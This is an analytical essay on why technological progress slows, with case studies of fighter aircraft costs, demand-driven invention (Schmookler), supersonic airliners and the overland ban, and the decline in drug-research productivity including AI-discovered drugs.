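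Older systems may be harder to translate. Microsoft set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" in a job advertisement. The essay *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun's translation, at nearly 50,000 lines a day, was faster than Microsoft's target, but Bun's creator supervised the work and Bun had excellent tests. A bank whose payment system has few tests and whose original programmers have retired would first have to find out what the system does.

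### Combat aircraft

A fighter aircraft has most of the difficulties that Bun avoided. Its parts are hard to separate because they share weight, space and power. A heavier radar needs more fuel, which adds more weight. Stealth makes the parts even harder to separate, because any change to the outer shape can affect how visible the aircraft is to radar. A failed flight test can also destroy the aircraft.

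In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, found that the price of a new fighter aircraft had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that the rise has continued with recent aircraft. Neither study adjusts for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* reports that, after inflation, the average price rose by around 7% a year from one generation of American fighters to the next, which is enough to double it every ten years.

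Fighter jets have become more complex. *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008) reports that the F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems and used software for 40% of its functions, while the F-35 has 130 subsystems and uses software for more than 90%. Any two subsystems might affect each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from 105 to 8,385. Most pairs probably don't interact, but engineers have to find out which ones do.

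Several studies by the research organisation RAND connect complexity to cost:

- Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004), in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, found that the time and money spent on testing had risen largely in step with complexity, despite greater use of computer simulation.
- Younossi, Kennedy and Graser (2001), in *Military Airframe Costs*, concluded that more complex airframes might cancel out the savings from new manufacturing methods.
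- RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) names stealth and lower weight among the causes, but also rules that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health.

The F-35 had to serve three armed services, including the Marines, who wanted it to take off and land vertically. A RAND researcher told Air & Space Forces Magazine that constant design changes to satisfy all three had added "complexity" costs greater than the savings from sharing a design. The three versions ended up with only about 40% in common.

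This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the price of an aircraft does not measure research productivity. A modern fighter costs more partly because it does more. CSIS also doubts that complexity is the main reason for the rise, citing a 2009 study by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no increase in cost. CSIS points instead to the small number of manufacturers left, contracts that reimburse companies for whatever they spend, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements.

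The Falcon 9 rocket supports that view. SpaceX spent about $400 million developing it, including the cost of a smaller predecessor. NASA then entered the rocket's specifications into a standard cost model, which predicted $4 billion for a conventional government programme and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one. All three figures are for a rocket with the same performance, so most of the difference came from how people organised the work. If fighters are similar, much of the cost of their complexity comes from what buyers ask for and how they pay for it.

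## Shrinking demand

Progress can stop for lack of demand even when engineers know how to continue. Makers of 8K televisions, for example, had a better screen ready but found few buyers. Shrinking demand is harder to recognise when nobody builds the better product. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how much of the slowdown in older industries is explained by shrinking demand.

### The dispute over slowing industries

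Industries usually grow fast when young and more slowly later. Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, measured this in American production figures going back to about 1870. Pig iron output, for example, was growing by 8.5% a year in 1875, 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895. In 122 of the 142 series he examined, growth slowed faster than population growth did.

Simon Kuznets had put most of the blame on technology in a 1930 book. According to Burns, Kuznets studied the history of six industries (cotton, wool, iron and steel, shoes, paper and copper) and found that technical progress was slowing in all but copper. Burns agreed that each improvement leaves less to improve. In the 1770s John Smeaton and James Watt cut a steam engine's coal use from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 9, a saving of 21 pounds that left at most 9 for later engineers to save.

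Burns also described demand-side causes. People can eat only so much, and every new product takes some sales from older ones. Progress in one industry can also shrink the market for another. Between 1916 and 1929, American railways cut the coal they used per unit of freight by about a quarter, which slowed the growth of coal mining.

Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, gave demand the leading role. His main work on the subject is a book of 1966, but he had already published much of the evidence. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, counted American patents in four industries and compared them with investment. The railways had the best data, including share prices, which reflect the profits that investors expect. These are the turning points in the smoothed figures:

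| Turning point | Share prices | Investment | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1889 | 1891 | 1892 |
| Trough | 1891–93 | 1897 | 1898 |
| Highest peak | 1908 | 1911 | 1912 |
| Trough | 1920 | 1917–20 | 1921 |
| Peak | 1928 | 1925 | 1928 |
| Trough | 1935 | 1933–34 | 1936 |

Patents turned last or tied for last every time. Part of the delay arose because the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, so invention and investment probably moved at about the same time.

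The recoveries in this table are better evidence for the role of demand than the long decline after 1912. If railway engineers had simply been running out of ideas, patents would have fallen and stayed down. Instead they rose again when investment did. Schmookler tested whether new inventions had caused the investment, using a list of about 250 important railway inventions and resolving doubtful dates in favour of that theory. Even so, the number of important inventions changed direction before investment six times, after it six times and in the same year twice.

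His explanation is that an invention costs about the same to develop whatever the size of its market, while the profit from it grows with sales. Suppose a new brake costs $1 million to develop and saves railways 1% of what they spend on brakes. It is worth developing if railways spend $200 million on brakes, but not if they spend $50 million. As a market shrinks, inventors therefore abandon small improvements first, although the ideas are as good as before.

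Schmookler noted in passing that the reverse happens in a growing market, where smaller and smaller improvements become worth pursuing. This affects how to interpret the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, since improvement per researcher can fall in a growing industry when its researchers take on projects that were once too small to pursue, even if the large projects are no harder than before.

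The other three industries fit the pattern less closely. Patents in oil refining rose twice, first with demand for lamp oil and then with demand for petrol. But farm patents declined after about 1915 while spending on farm machinery generally rose, and in papermaking the important inventions may have come before the investment.

For his 1966 book, Schmookler compared up to 23 industries and found that differences in their investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents on the equipment they used, according to Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982). When Scherer repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries, the figure was 54%. In another version of the calculation, an industry with twice the investment had only about 60% more patents on its equipment. For inventions of new materials, the size of the market accounted for only 15% to 20% of the variation.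 So inventors do follow the market, but less closely than in Schmookler's sample, which leaned towards older industries such as clothing and paper.

In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), Nathan Rosenberg disputed a different part of Schmookler's argument. Schmookler had in effect assumed that, given the state of science, inventors could supply inventions equally easily in every industry. Rosenberg replied that some branches of science develop much later than others, so some inventions become possible much later than others, however much people want them. Demand for a tuberculosis cure, for example, was enormous throughout the nineteenth century, but doctors had no effective drug until the 1940s.

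Rosenberg concluded that economists had to study failures, which patents do not record, to learn how much the supply of knowledge matters. Schmookler himself described "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand" in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity*, also from 1962. This is consistent with Rosenberg's objection, because something other than demand must be causing the lag.

The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. According to Scherer, Schmookler accepted in his 1966 book that firms in fields with a rich base of knowledge, such as chemicals and electronics, produce more inventions for their size. Schmookler thought that knowledge largely determined which firms made the inventions, and demand determined which industries they made them for. His evidence is strong for the ups and downs of an established industry, where the basic knowledge already exists, but it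 does little to explain why people waited centuries for a cure.

### Four forms of shrinking demand

Buyers, funders and rules can stop rewarding improvement in several ways, and each has a different remedy.

| Form | Example | What could restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| The want is satisfied | Televisions sharper than viewers can see | A new use for the product |
| The next gain costs more than buyers will pay | Solar panels with five layers | A cheaper design, or richer buyers |
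| Rules forbid the use | Supersonic airliners over the United States | A change in the rules |
| The market fails to reward the better product | Efficient heat pumps in rented houses | A way for whoever pays to share the benefit |

People may pass up a better product because the one they have is good enough or because the new one costs too much. Imagining that the better product is free helps show which reason applies. Most viewers would hardly notice the extra pixels on a free 8K television, but a homeowner would want free solar panels that produced more electricity from the same roof.

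In the rented house, the landlord buys the cheap heat pump even though the better one is worth its price, because the landlord pays for the pump and the tenant pays the electricity bill. Research has a similar problem. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky and they capture only part of its value. Ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth without hearing it, and after hearing it has no need to pay.

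Patents only partly solve this problem. A market that rewards research poorly explains why progress is slow, but it can explain a slowdown only if the rewards have got worse, perhaps because copying became easier.

Shrinking demand usually shows up as research effort falling or moving elsewhere. When road transport took business from the railways, Schmookler writes, "investors and inventors simply turned to more remunerative fields". Chipmakers, by contrast, kept hiring researchers because customers still wanted better chips.

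A fall in research effort does not prove that demand shrank, since funders also give up when ideas run out. It helps to know whether results per researcher fell before the researchers left, and what the researchers did next. If engineers keep improving the same product in some other way, they have not run out of ideas for it.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airliners cruised at a little over 300 kilometres an hour in the late 1930s and at about 900 by the early 1960s, but then they stopped getting faster. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, and the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, both cruise at about Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound.

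The increase stopped near the speed of sound because drag on most airliners starts to climb steeply somewhere between Mach 0.8 and 0.9. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so some of it exceeds the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Where this air slows down again, it forms a shock wave, which increases drag. Designers can delay this rise in drag by sweeping the wings back and changing their shape, but an aircraft that flies faster than sound always produces shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom.

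In level flight, the force the engines must provide is

thrust = weight / lift-to-drag ratio

The ratio of lift to drag was about 17 for an early 747 and about 7 for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, at its cruising speed of Mach 2. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne of aircraft. It also weighed about twice as much per passenger at take-off, partly because it carried so much fuel. Its engines' unusual efficiency at Mach 2 made up for some of this, but it still burned nearly three times as much fuel per seat as the 747.

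Physics did not stop airliners from flying faster, but it made speed expensive, and passengers had to decide whether it was worth the money. Concorde carried its first passengers in 1976 and made its last flight in 2003. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that it flew at about 1,350 miles an hour and halved the flying time between New York and London.

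Concorde used about 740 kilograms of fuel per seat from London to New York, while a recent airliner such as the 787 uses about 120. If fuel costs $0.80 a kilogram, the extra 620 kilograms cost about $500. They save about three and a half hours, so each hour saved costs about $140 in fuel, before the higher costs of maintenance and of the aircraft itself. Some bankers and film stars would pay that, but most people on holiday would not. British Airways and Air France flew only 14 Concordes between them, and the British and French governments had paid for the development.

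Time spent on the ground also reduces the value of speed. Suppose a passenger spends four hours getting to, through and from airports. Halving a seven-hour flight shortens the whole journey from 11 hours to 7.5, but halving a two-hour flight shortens it only from six hours to five. The pump designers in the earlier example had the same problem because they could not shorten their ten-day wear test.

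In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would have flown just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower running costs to extra speed, and Boeing dropped the project the following year. Boeing used much of the same technology in the 787, which flies at the usual speed and burns about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it was designed to replace.

The Sonic Cruiser is good evidence that weak demand for speed, rather than a shortage of ideas, kept airliners from getting faster. Boeing's engineers could have used their improvements to increase speed or save fuel, and their customers chose to save fuel. Research on airliners continued, but cruising speed has stayed flat since the 1960s, while fuel burned per seat has fallen for decades.

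### The ban on supersonic flight over land

The United States also discouraged faster airliners by banning civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the ban to public opinion surveys about noise. The magazine *Aerospace America* mentions complaints of annoyance and damage after test flights by military aircraft.

The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because airlines could still fly supersonically over the oceans and nobody built a successor to Concorde for those routes. But Schmookler's argument about market size applies here, because the ban also made ocean flights less profitable by reducing the number of aircraft a manufacturer could sell. If a supersonic airliner costs $10 billion to develop, a manufacturer that sells 500 has to recover $20 million on each. If the ban leaves only enough routes for 100, it has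 to recover $100 million on each.

The ban also removed most of the reward for making supersonic flight quieter, because it limited speed rather than noise. A company that worked out how to fly supersonically without disturbing anyone would still have needed special permission for its flights.

That may now be changing. On 6 June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remove the barriers to supersonic flight, and on 2 July 2026 the agency proposed to repeal the ban, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* explains that the proposal would let an aircraft exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure of its boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom reached nearly 2 pounds per square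 foot.

An aircraft can meet the limit by keeping its boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the boom bends upwards as it descends from the cold air at cruising height into the warmer air below. If the aircraft's ground speed is lower than the speed of sound at the ground, the boom turns back up before reaching it. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second at a height of 11 kilometres and 340 at the ground, so in still air the aircraft can fly at up to about Mach 1.15 (340/295).

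The American company Boom Supersonic has used this technique, known as Mach cutoff, in its small XB-1 test aircraft, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). The XB-1 first broke the sound barrier on 28 January 2025. At Mach 1.15, an airliner would be about a third faster than today's and would save just over an hour between New York and Los Angeles, a much smaller gain than Concorde's.

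Flying faster over land would require an aircraft with a much weaker boom. NASA is testing one, the X-59, whose long, thin shape is meant to soften the shock waves. It reached Mach 1.1 over California in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*). Even if the FAA adopts its proposal, manufacturers will not have all the rules they need. The agency must also set noise limits for take-off and landing, and revisit the limit for cruising once it has more test data (AAAE, *FAA Releases Proposed Rule to Enable Supersonic Flight Over Land*).

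Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 kilometres an hour. On 21 November 2026 the company ran the core of its new engine for the first time. InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026) reports that the same core will power a 42-megawatt turbine to generate electricity, including for data centres, and that Boom expects to sell the turbine before it finishes the aircraft engine. A few weeks earlier, Spider's Web's *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (2026) reported that one of Overture's largest customers no longer believed the aircraft would be ready in 2029.

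Boom's engineers are working first for the customers most willing to pay, as Schmookler would have expected. This need not hurt the airliner, because data centres may pay for much of the development of an engine that airlines would not have financed on their own.

### Whether a cheaper design can revive demand

Speeds would have kept rising after the 1960s only if saving an hour had become cheaper or passengers had come to value that hour more. The fuel figures for London to New York show how much various changes would help.

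| Change | Fuel per supersonic seat | Fuel per ordinary seat | Extra fuel cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 kg | 120 kg | $142 |
| Both aircraft use a fifth less fuel | 592 kg | 96 kg | $113 |
| Only the supersonic aircraft improves, and uses half | 370 kg | 120 kg | $57 |
| Fuel doubles in price | 740 kg | 120 kg | $283 |

Lighter materials and better engines also help ordinary airliners, so they make supersonic flight only a little more attractive. A wing with less drag at supersonic speeds would help supersonic flight more, because slower aircraft gain nothing from it. A rise in the price of oil can outweigh either kind of improvement, and the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde's first commercial flight.

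Demand can also recover without a new design. A passenger who would pay $60 to save an hour today, and whose income and willingness to pay both grow by 2% a year, would pay $142 in about 43 years. A cheaper aircraft would bring that date forward, and the larger market would then spread the development cost over more aircraft.

Better design has already weakened the case for the ban on supersonic flight. The US Department of Transportation justifies the proposed repeal partly by citing new technology and flight techniques that keep sonic booms from reaching the ground. Design could weaken the case because the ban rested on a nuisance that engineers could reduce. Much of their work was on experimental aircraft, some of it paid for by NASA, because the ban had left airlines little reason to order a quiet supersonic airliner.

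## How to tell the causes apart, with new drugs as the test

The cause of a slowdown is unusually easy to identify in airliners, because Boeing offered its customers more speed and they chose lower fuel bills. In most fields nobody offers customers such a choice, so forecasters have to infer the cause from less direct evidence. Many start with a chart of past performance, which is one of the weakest kinds of evidence.

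### Two curves that look the same

Suppose two technologies follow the logistic equation with an *r* of 20% a year, but the first has a ceiling of 100 units and the second a ceiling of 1,000. When performance is 5 units, the first grows by 20% × (1 − 5/100), or 19.0% a year, and the second by 20% × (1 − 5/1,000), or 19.9%. Real growth rates vary from year to year by more than this difference of 0.9 percentage points because of recessions, product delays and measurement errors.

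| Years before or after both reach 5 units | Performance, ceiling of 100 | Performance, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 before | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 before | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 after | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 after | 28 | 36 |
| 20 after | 74 | 215 |
| 30 after | 96 | 670 |

A forecaster with ten years of data up to that point would see two curves at most 4% apart, yet twenty years later one technology performs almost three times as well as the other. The forecaster also has to estimate *r* from the same data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If *r* were 20.95% for the technology with the low ceiling, both would grow at 19.9%.

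By 50 units the difference is obvious, because the technology with the low ceiling is growing at 10% and the other at 19%. But by then the low-ceiling technology can double only once more.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives the real example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100, mainly because people are having fewer children. Nobody could have learned that from a chart of total population.

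### Evidence that separates the causes

Five other kinds of evidence are more useful. The table gives the pattern to expect if a single cause is at work.

| Evidence | Physical bound | Fishing-out | Complexity cost | Shrinking demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom to a bound derived from a law of nature | Small | Any size | Any size | Any size |
| Research effort | Steady or rising until funders give up | Steady or rising until funders give up | Steady or rising until funders give up | Falls or moves elsewhere |
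| Ideas per researcher | Each idea adds less, whatever the method | Fewer ideas work or beat the best so far | As many proposals, but each takes more work to finish | Steady |
| Effect of a new tool or design | None beyond the bound | A burst of easy finds, then another slowdown | Large if it shortens the slowest step, otherwise small | Small, unless it lowers the price |
| Price buyers pay for further gains | High | High | High | Low |

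Small headroom comes closest to identifying the cause by itself. A motor that is 99.13% efficient can gain less than one percentage point, which explains its slow improvement without any evidence about its designers' careers. Large headroom rules out a physical limit but leaves the other three causes open.

A fall in research effort points to shrinking demand only if it came before any fall in results per researcher.

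Counting ideas per researcher is harder, because the result depends on whether you count proposals or finished improvements. Bun's programmers knew how they wanted to fix its memory leaks, so a slowdown would have appeared in a count of finished improvements but not in a count of proposals. A large gap between the two counts suggests that complexity, or some other obstacle, is keeping ideas from being used.

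The arrival of a new tool is the closest thing to an experiment for telling these causes apart. The rush of discoveries that followed the telescope suggests fishing-out, meaning that people had already made most of the discoveries they could make without it. If a tool makes one step a thousand times faster and overall progress doesn't speed up, this shows that the step was not what held people back.

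The relevant measure of demand is how much buyers would pay for the next improvement, and total sales can be high even when that amount is low. Millions of people buy televisions every year, but few will pay extra for more pixels.

All this is simplest when one cause acts alone. Drug research is a harder test because one cause there can set off another.

### A hundredfold fall in new drugs per dollar

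Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, a total fall of about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues examined this decline in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They called it Eroom's Law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

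This measure counts drugs rather than percentage growth, so the objection about the sales team does not apply. A dollar of research did produce fewer drugs. If harder ideas alone explained the decline, β in Jones's equation would have to be above 1, which is fishing-out in the strict sense.

Some of the fall comes from measuring effort in dollars, since scientists' pay tends to rise faster than prices. If pay outpaced prices by 1.5% a year, that would account for a factor of 2.4 over 60 years and leave a fall of about fortyfold to explain. In a later essay, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell notes that the number of new drugs approved stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while the cost of each one grew.

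Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes in 2012:

- *Competition from existing medicines.* They compared drug companies to songwriters whose every new song has to be better than the Beatles, while the Beatles' own records are free and nobody tires of them.
- *Cautious regulation.* Regulators ask for more evidence after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and they rarely relax the rules later.
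- *Overspending.* Research had paid well in the past, so companies kept adding staff and projects.
- *Faith in brute-force screening.* Companies began to test huge numbers of molecules against single proteins and overestimated how often a molecule that acts on the protein would help a patient.

Competition from old medicines is a form of shrinking demand. Stricter regulation requires more checks on every drug, which resembles the effect of complexity, although the extra work comes from the rule as well as from the drug itself. The other two don't fit any of the four causes of slowing progress, because they are mistakes in how companies spend money and a company could correct them without new science.

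Scannell argues that a good explanation must account for both the size of the fall and its gradual pace. Regulation has a hard time meeting that standard, because a single new law would raise costs once, whereas explaining Eroom's Law requires a cause that kept getting worse for 60 years.

### Whether the easy drugs are gone

Thorstad uses the same figures as an example of good ideas becoming harder to find, and argues that earlier researchers had already identified many of the promising drugs. Scannell had doubted this explanation, and *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) sets out four objections to it.

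People who say the low-hanging fruit has gone seldom specify what the fruit is. They could mean molecules, proteins for drugs to act on, or diseases that are simple to treat. Chemists won't run out of molecules, since the number they could make is practically infinite, and Scannell also cites evidence that many possible drug targets remain unused.

Past discoveries may also look easier than they were, as the long wait for a tuberculosis drug suggests.

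The argument can also be circular. If the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research now produces fewer drugs per dollar, then "harder to find" only restates that decline. The growth identity has the same weakness.

The remaining objection is that an existing drug makes the next one less valuable without making it harder to discover. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the original price. Generics have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. According to Scannell, companies found nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, and the cheap copies now discourage them from looking for more.

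That objection is only partly right, because a good existing drug can make a new one much harder to *prove*. Suppose 40% of patients recover on a dummy pill and 80% on a new drug. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 20 patients in each group to show the difference. If 84% recover on the next drug and it is tested against the 80% drug, the trial needs about 1,440 in each group, roughly 70 times as many, even though the drug may have been no harder to invent.

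### Why a better test beats more candidates

Before trying a drug on people, a company tests many candidates on proteins, cells or animals and keeps the most promising. Scannell and Bosley use the term *predictive validity* for how well such a test ranks candidates. They measure it as the correlation between the test results and the results in people. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

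A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and the company picks the candidate with the highest score. The best of 1,000 scores is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but part of that high score is luck. On average, the true quality of the chosen candidate is

correlation × highest score

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
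|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.20 | 2.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than testing ten times as many candidates, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many. A company that replaces a slow animal test (correlation 0.6) with a fast protein test (correlation 0.4) can screen 100 times as many molecules and still end up with a worse drug.

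Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the drug candidates that pass a test would go on to succeed in people. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between test results and outcomes in people by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many candidates, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change in the number screened.

They also compared one good test with a series of weaker ones. In this example, one candidate in ten is good enough to succeed, each test is set so that a tenth of the original candidates would pass it, and the tests correlate with one another as closely as they do with the final outcome.

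| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened for each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 739 |

Real successes also made up a larger share of the candidates that passed the single good test than of those that passed the series of two or three. With four tests at a correlation of 0.3, just over half of the candidates that passed all four were still failures.

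This would explain how research could get worse while its tools got better. During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules at once, increased the number a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. Screening became ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tested few compounds, but often directly on patients, which was an excellent guide to what would work. Scannell notes that some of what they did would horrify people today.

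Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests also tend to become redundant. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure were good guides to human patients, so researchers found good drugs for both conditions. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the diseases and therefore in the tests. They moved on to conditions with poor tests, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. This is a narrower kind of fishing-out, in which researchers have used up the diseases they know how to study in a laboratory.

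The mathematics is sound, but it is still a hypothesis that the average correlation fell between 1950 and 2010. Nobody has measured it, and Scannell and Bosley accept that any estimate would be an educated guess. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over into randomised trials in people, and reports that in stroke research nobody has found evidence of animal results carrying over to patients. These findings are good evidence that many tests are poor, but not that tests used to be better. The higher failure rate of drugs in human trials since the 1970s is closer to the evidence needed, though a drug can also fail because it has to beat a better rival.

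### What changed after 2010

The fall in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, and a modest recovery followed. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 new drugs in 2025 and an average of about 47 a year over the past decade, roughly double the earlier rate. Approvals vary a lot from year to year, from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018.

If chemists had been using up a fixed supply of possible drugs, the decline should have continued. Scannell attributes the recovery to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have the fault and base a laboratory test on it. This works well for many rare diseases and some cancers, but much less well for common diseases with many causes. Half of the new drugs in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans.

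The recovery is smaller than the count of drugs suggests, because the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. If the number of drugs doubles while each one suits half as many people, the same number of patients could benefit. Regulation also changed. Congress created an FDA programme for "breakthrough" therapies in 2012, and in 2025, 72% of new drugs went through at least one of the agency's programmes for speeding up development or review, including that one. Easier approval could therefore explain some of the improvement that Scannell attributes to genetics.

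While approvals were rising, the return that the largest drug companies could expect on their research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. Deloitte blames the fall on higher costs, longer development times and smaller groups of patients. The return rose to 7.0% in 2025, but it would have been 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes.

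Deloitte also estimates that the cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion to $2.67 billion between 2010 and 2025, and says that inflation was not the main reason. This may understate inflation's role, since American prices rose by nearly half over the period and the real increase was only about 50%. Deloitte attributes much of the rise to more complicated trials and to patients who are harder to recruit, which are costs of complexity.

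The success of the GLP-1 drugs shows that the Beatles argument, that cheap older drugs reduce the reward for developing new ones, has limits. Diabetes already had cheap generic treatments, yet DCAT's *Mid-Year Review* reports revenues of $8.7 billion for the diabetes drug Mounjaro in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers will still pay for a large improvement on an old drug, so cheap generics mainly remove the reward for small improvements.

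### Drugs designed with AI

AI is a newer test of where the bottleneck lies, because it can speed up the design of molecules far more than it speeds up trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no fully approved drug that AI discovered. Several AI-discovered drugs are now in late trials.

| Drug | Disease | Role of AI | Latest result |
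|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | Succeeded in phase 3, with an FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Identified the target and designed the molecule | Promising in phase 2a, with phase 3 under way since September 2026 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | In phase 3, with results due from late 2028 |
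| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. It also did better than Sotyktu, an approved psoriasis pill, according to BioWorld's *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. But Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics simulations, and the company's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Sotyktu blocks the same protein and had already helped patients in a trial before Nimbus identified its compound in 2020, so Nimbus needed a better molecule for a target that researchers already had good reason to trust.

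Rentosertib is a harder test, because nobody had linked its target to lung scarring before. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that its developers took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the final tests before human trials. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, which divided 71 patients among three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients. The phase 3 trial will take about twice as long as designing the drug did, following about 320 patients for a year each, and the main results should arrive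 around October 2029.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last into later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety. According to the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25% to 30% through phase 3, so about 6% get through all three. Raising the phase 1 figure to 90% would bring the total to about 8%. Many drugs turn out not to work in phase 2, and doubling the figure for that phase instead would bring the total to about 13%.

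These results fit Scannell's view that chemistry is rarely the slowest step, but they are too few to confirm it. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will be more informative than zasocitinib's approval, because it will test whether AI can pick a new target that matters in patients.

### Which causes the drug case supports

New drugs provide no evidence of a physical limit. Nobody has derived a maximum for the number of useful drugs, and even good new ones leave room for improvement. For example, AJMC (2026) reports that only about 25% to 33% of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib reached PASI 100, meaning completely clear skin.

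Demand didn't shrink across the whole industry either, since companies kept spending more. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. It then fell by 3.9%, partly because the data company Citeline changed how it collects its figures.

The best-supported explanation is a bottleneck in testing. Decades of faster chemistry and screening did not raise the number of drugs per dollar, and *Badapple*, a paper on screening methods, describes a consensus that testing more molecules is not enough. Output recovered mainly in diseases where genetics had given researchers better tests. The bottleneck is largely due to complexity, because the body has so many interacting parts that a molecule's effect on one protein is a poor guide to its effect on a patient.

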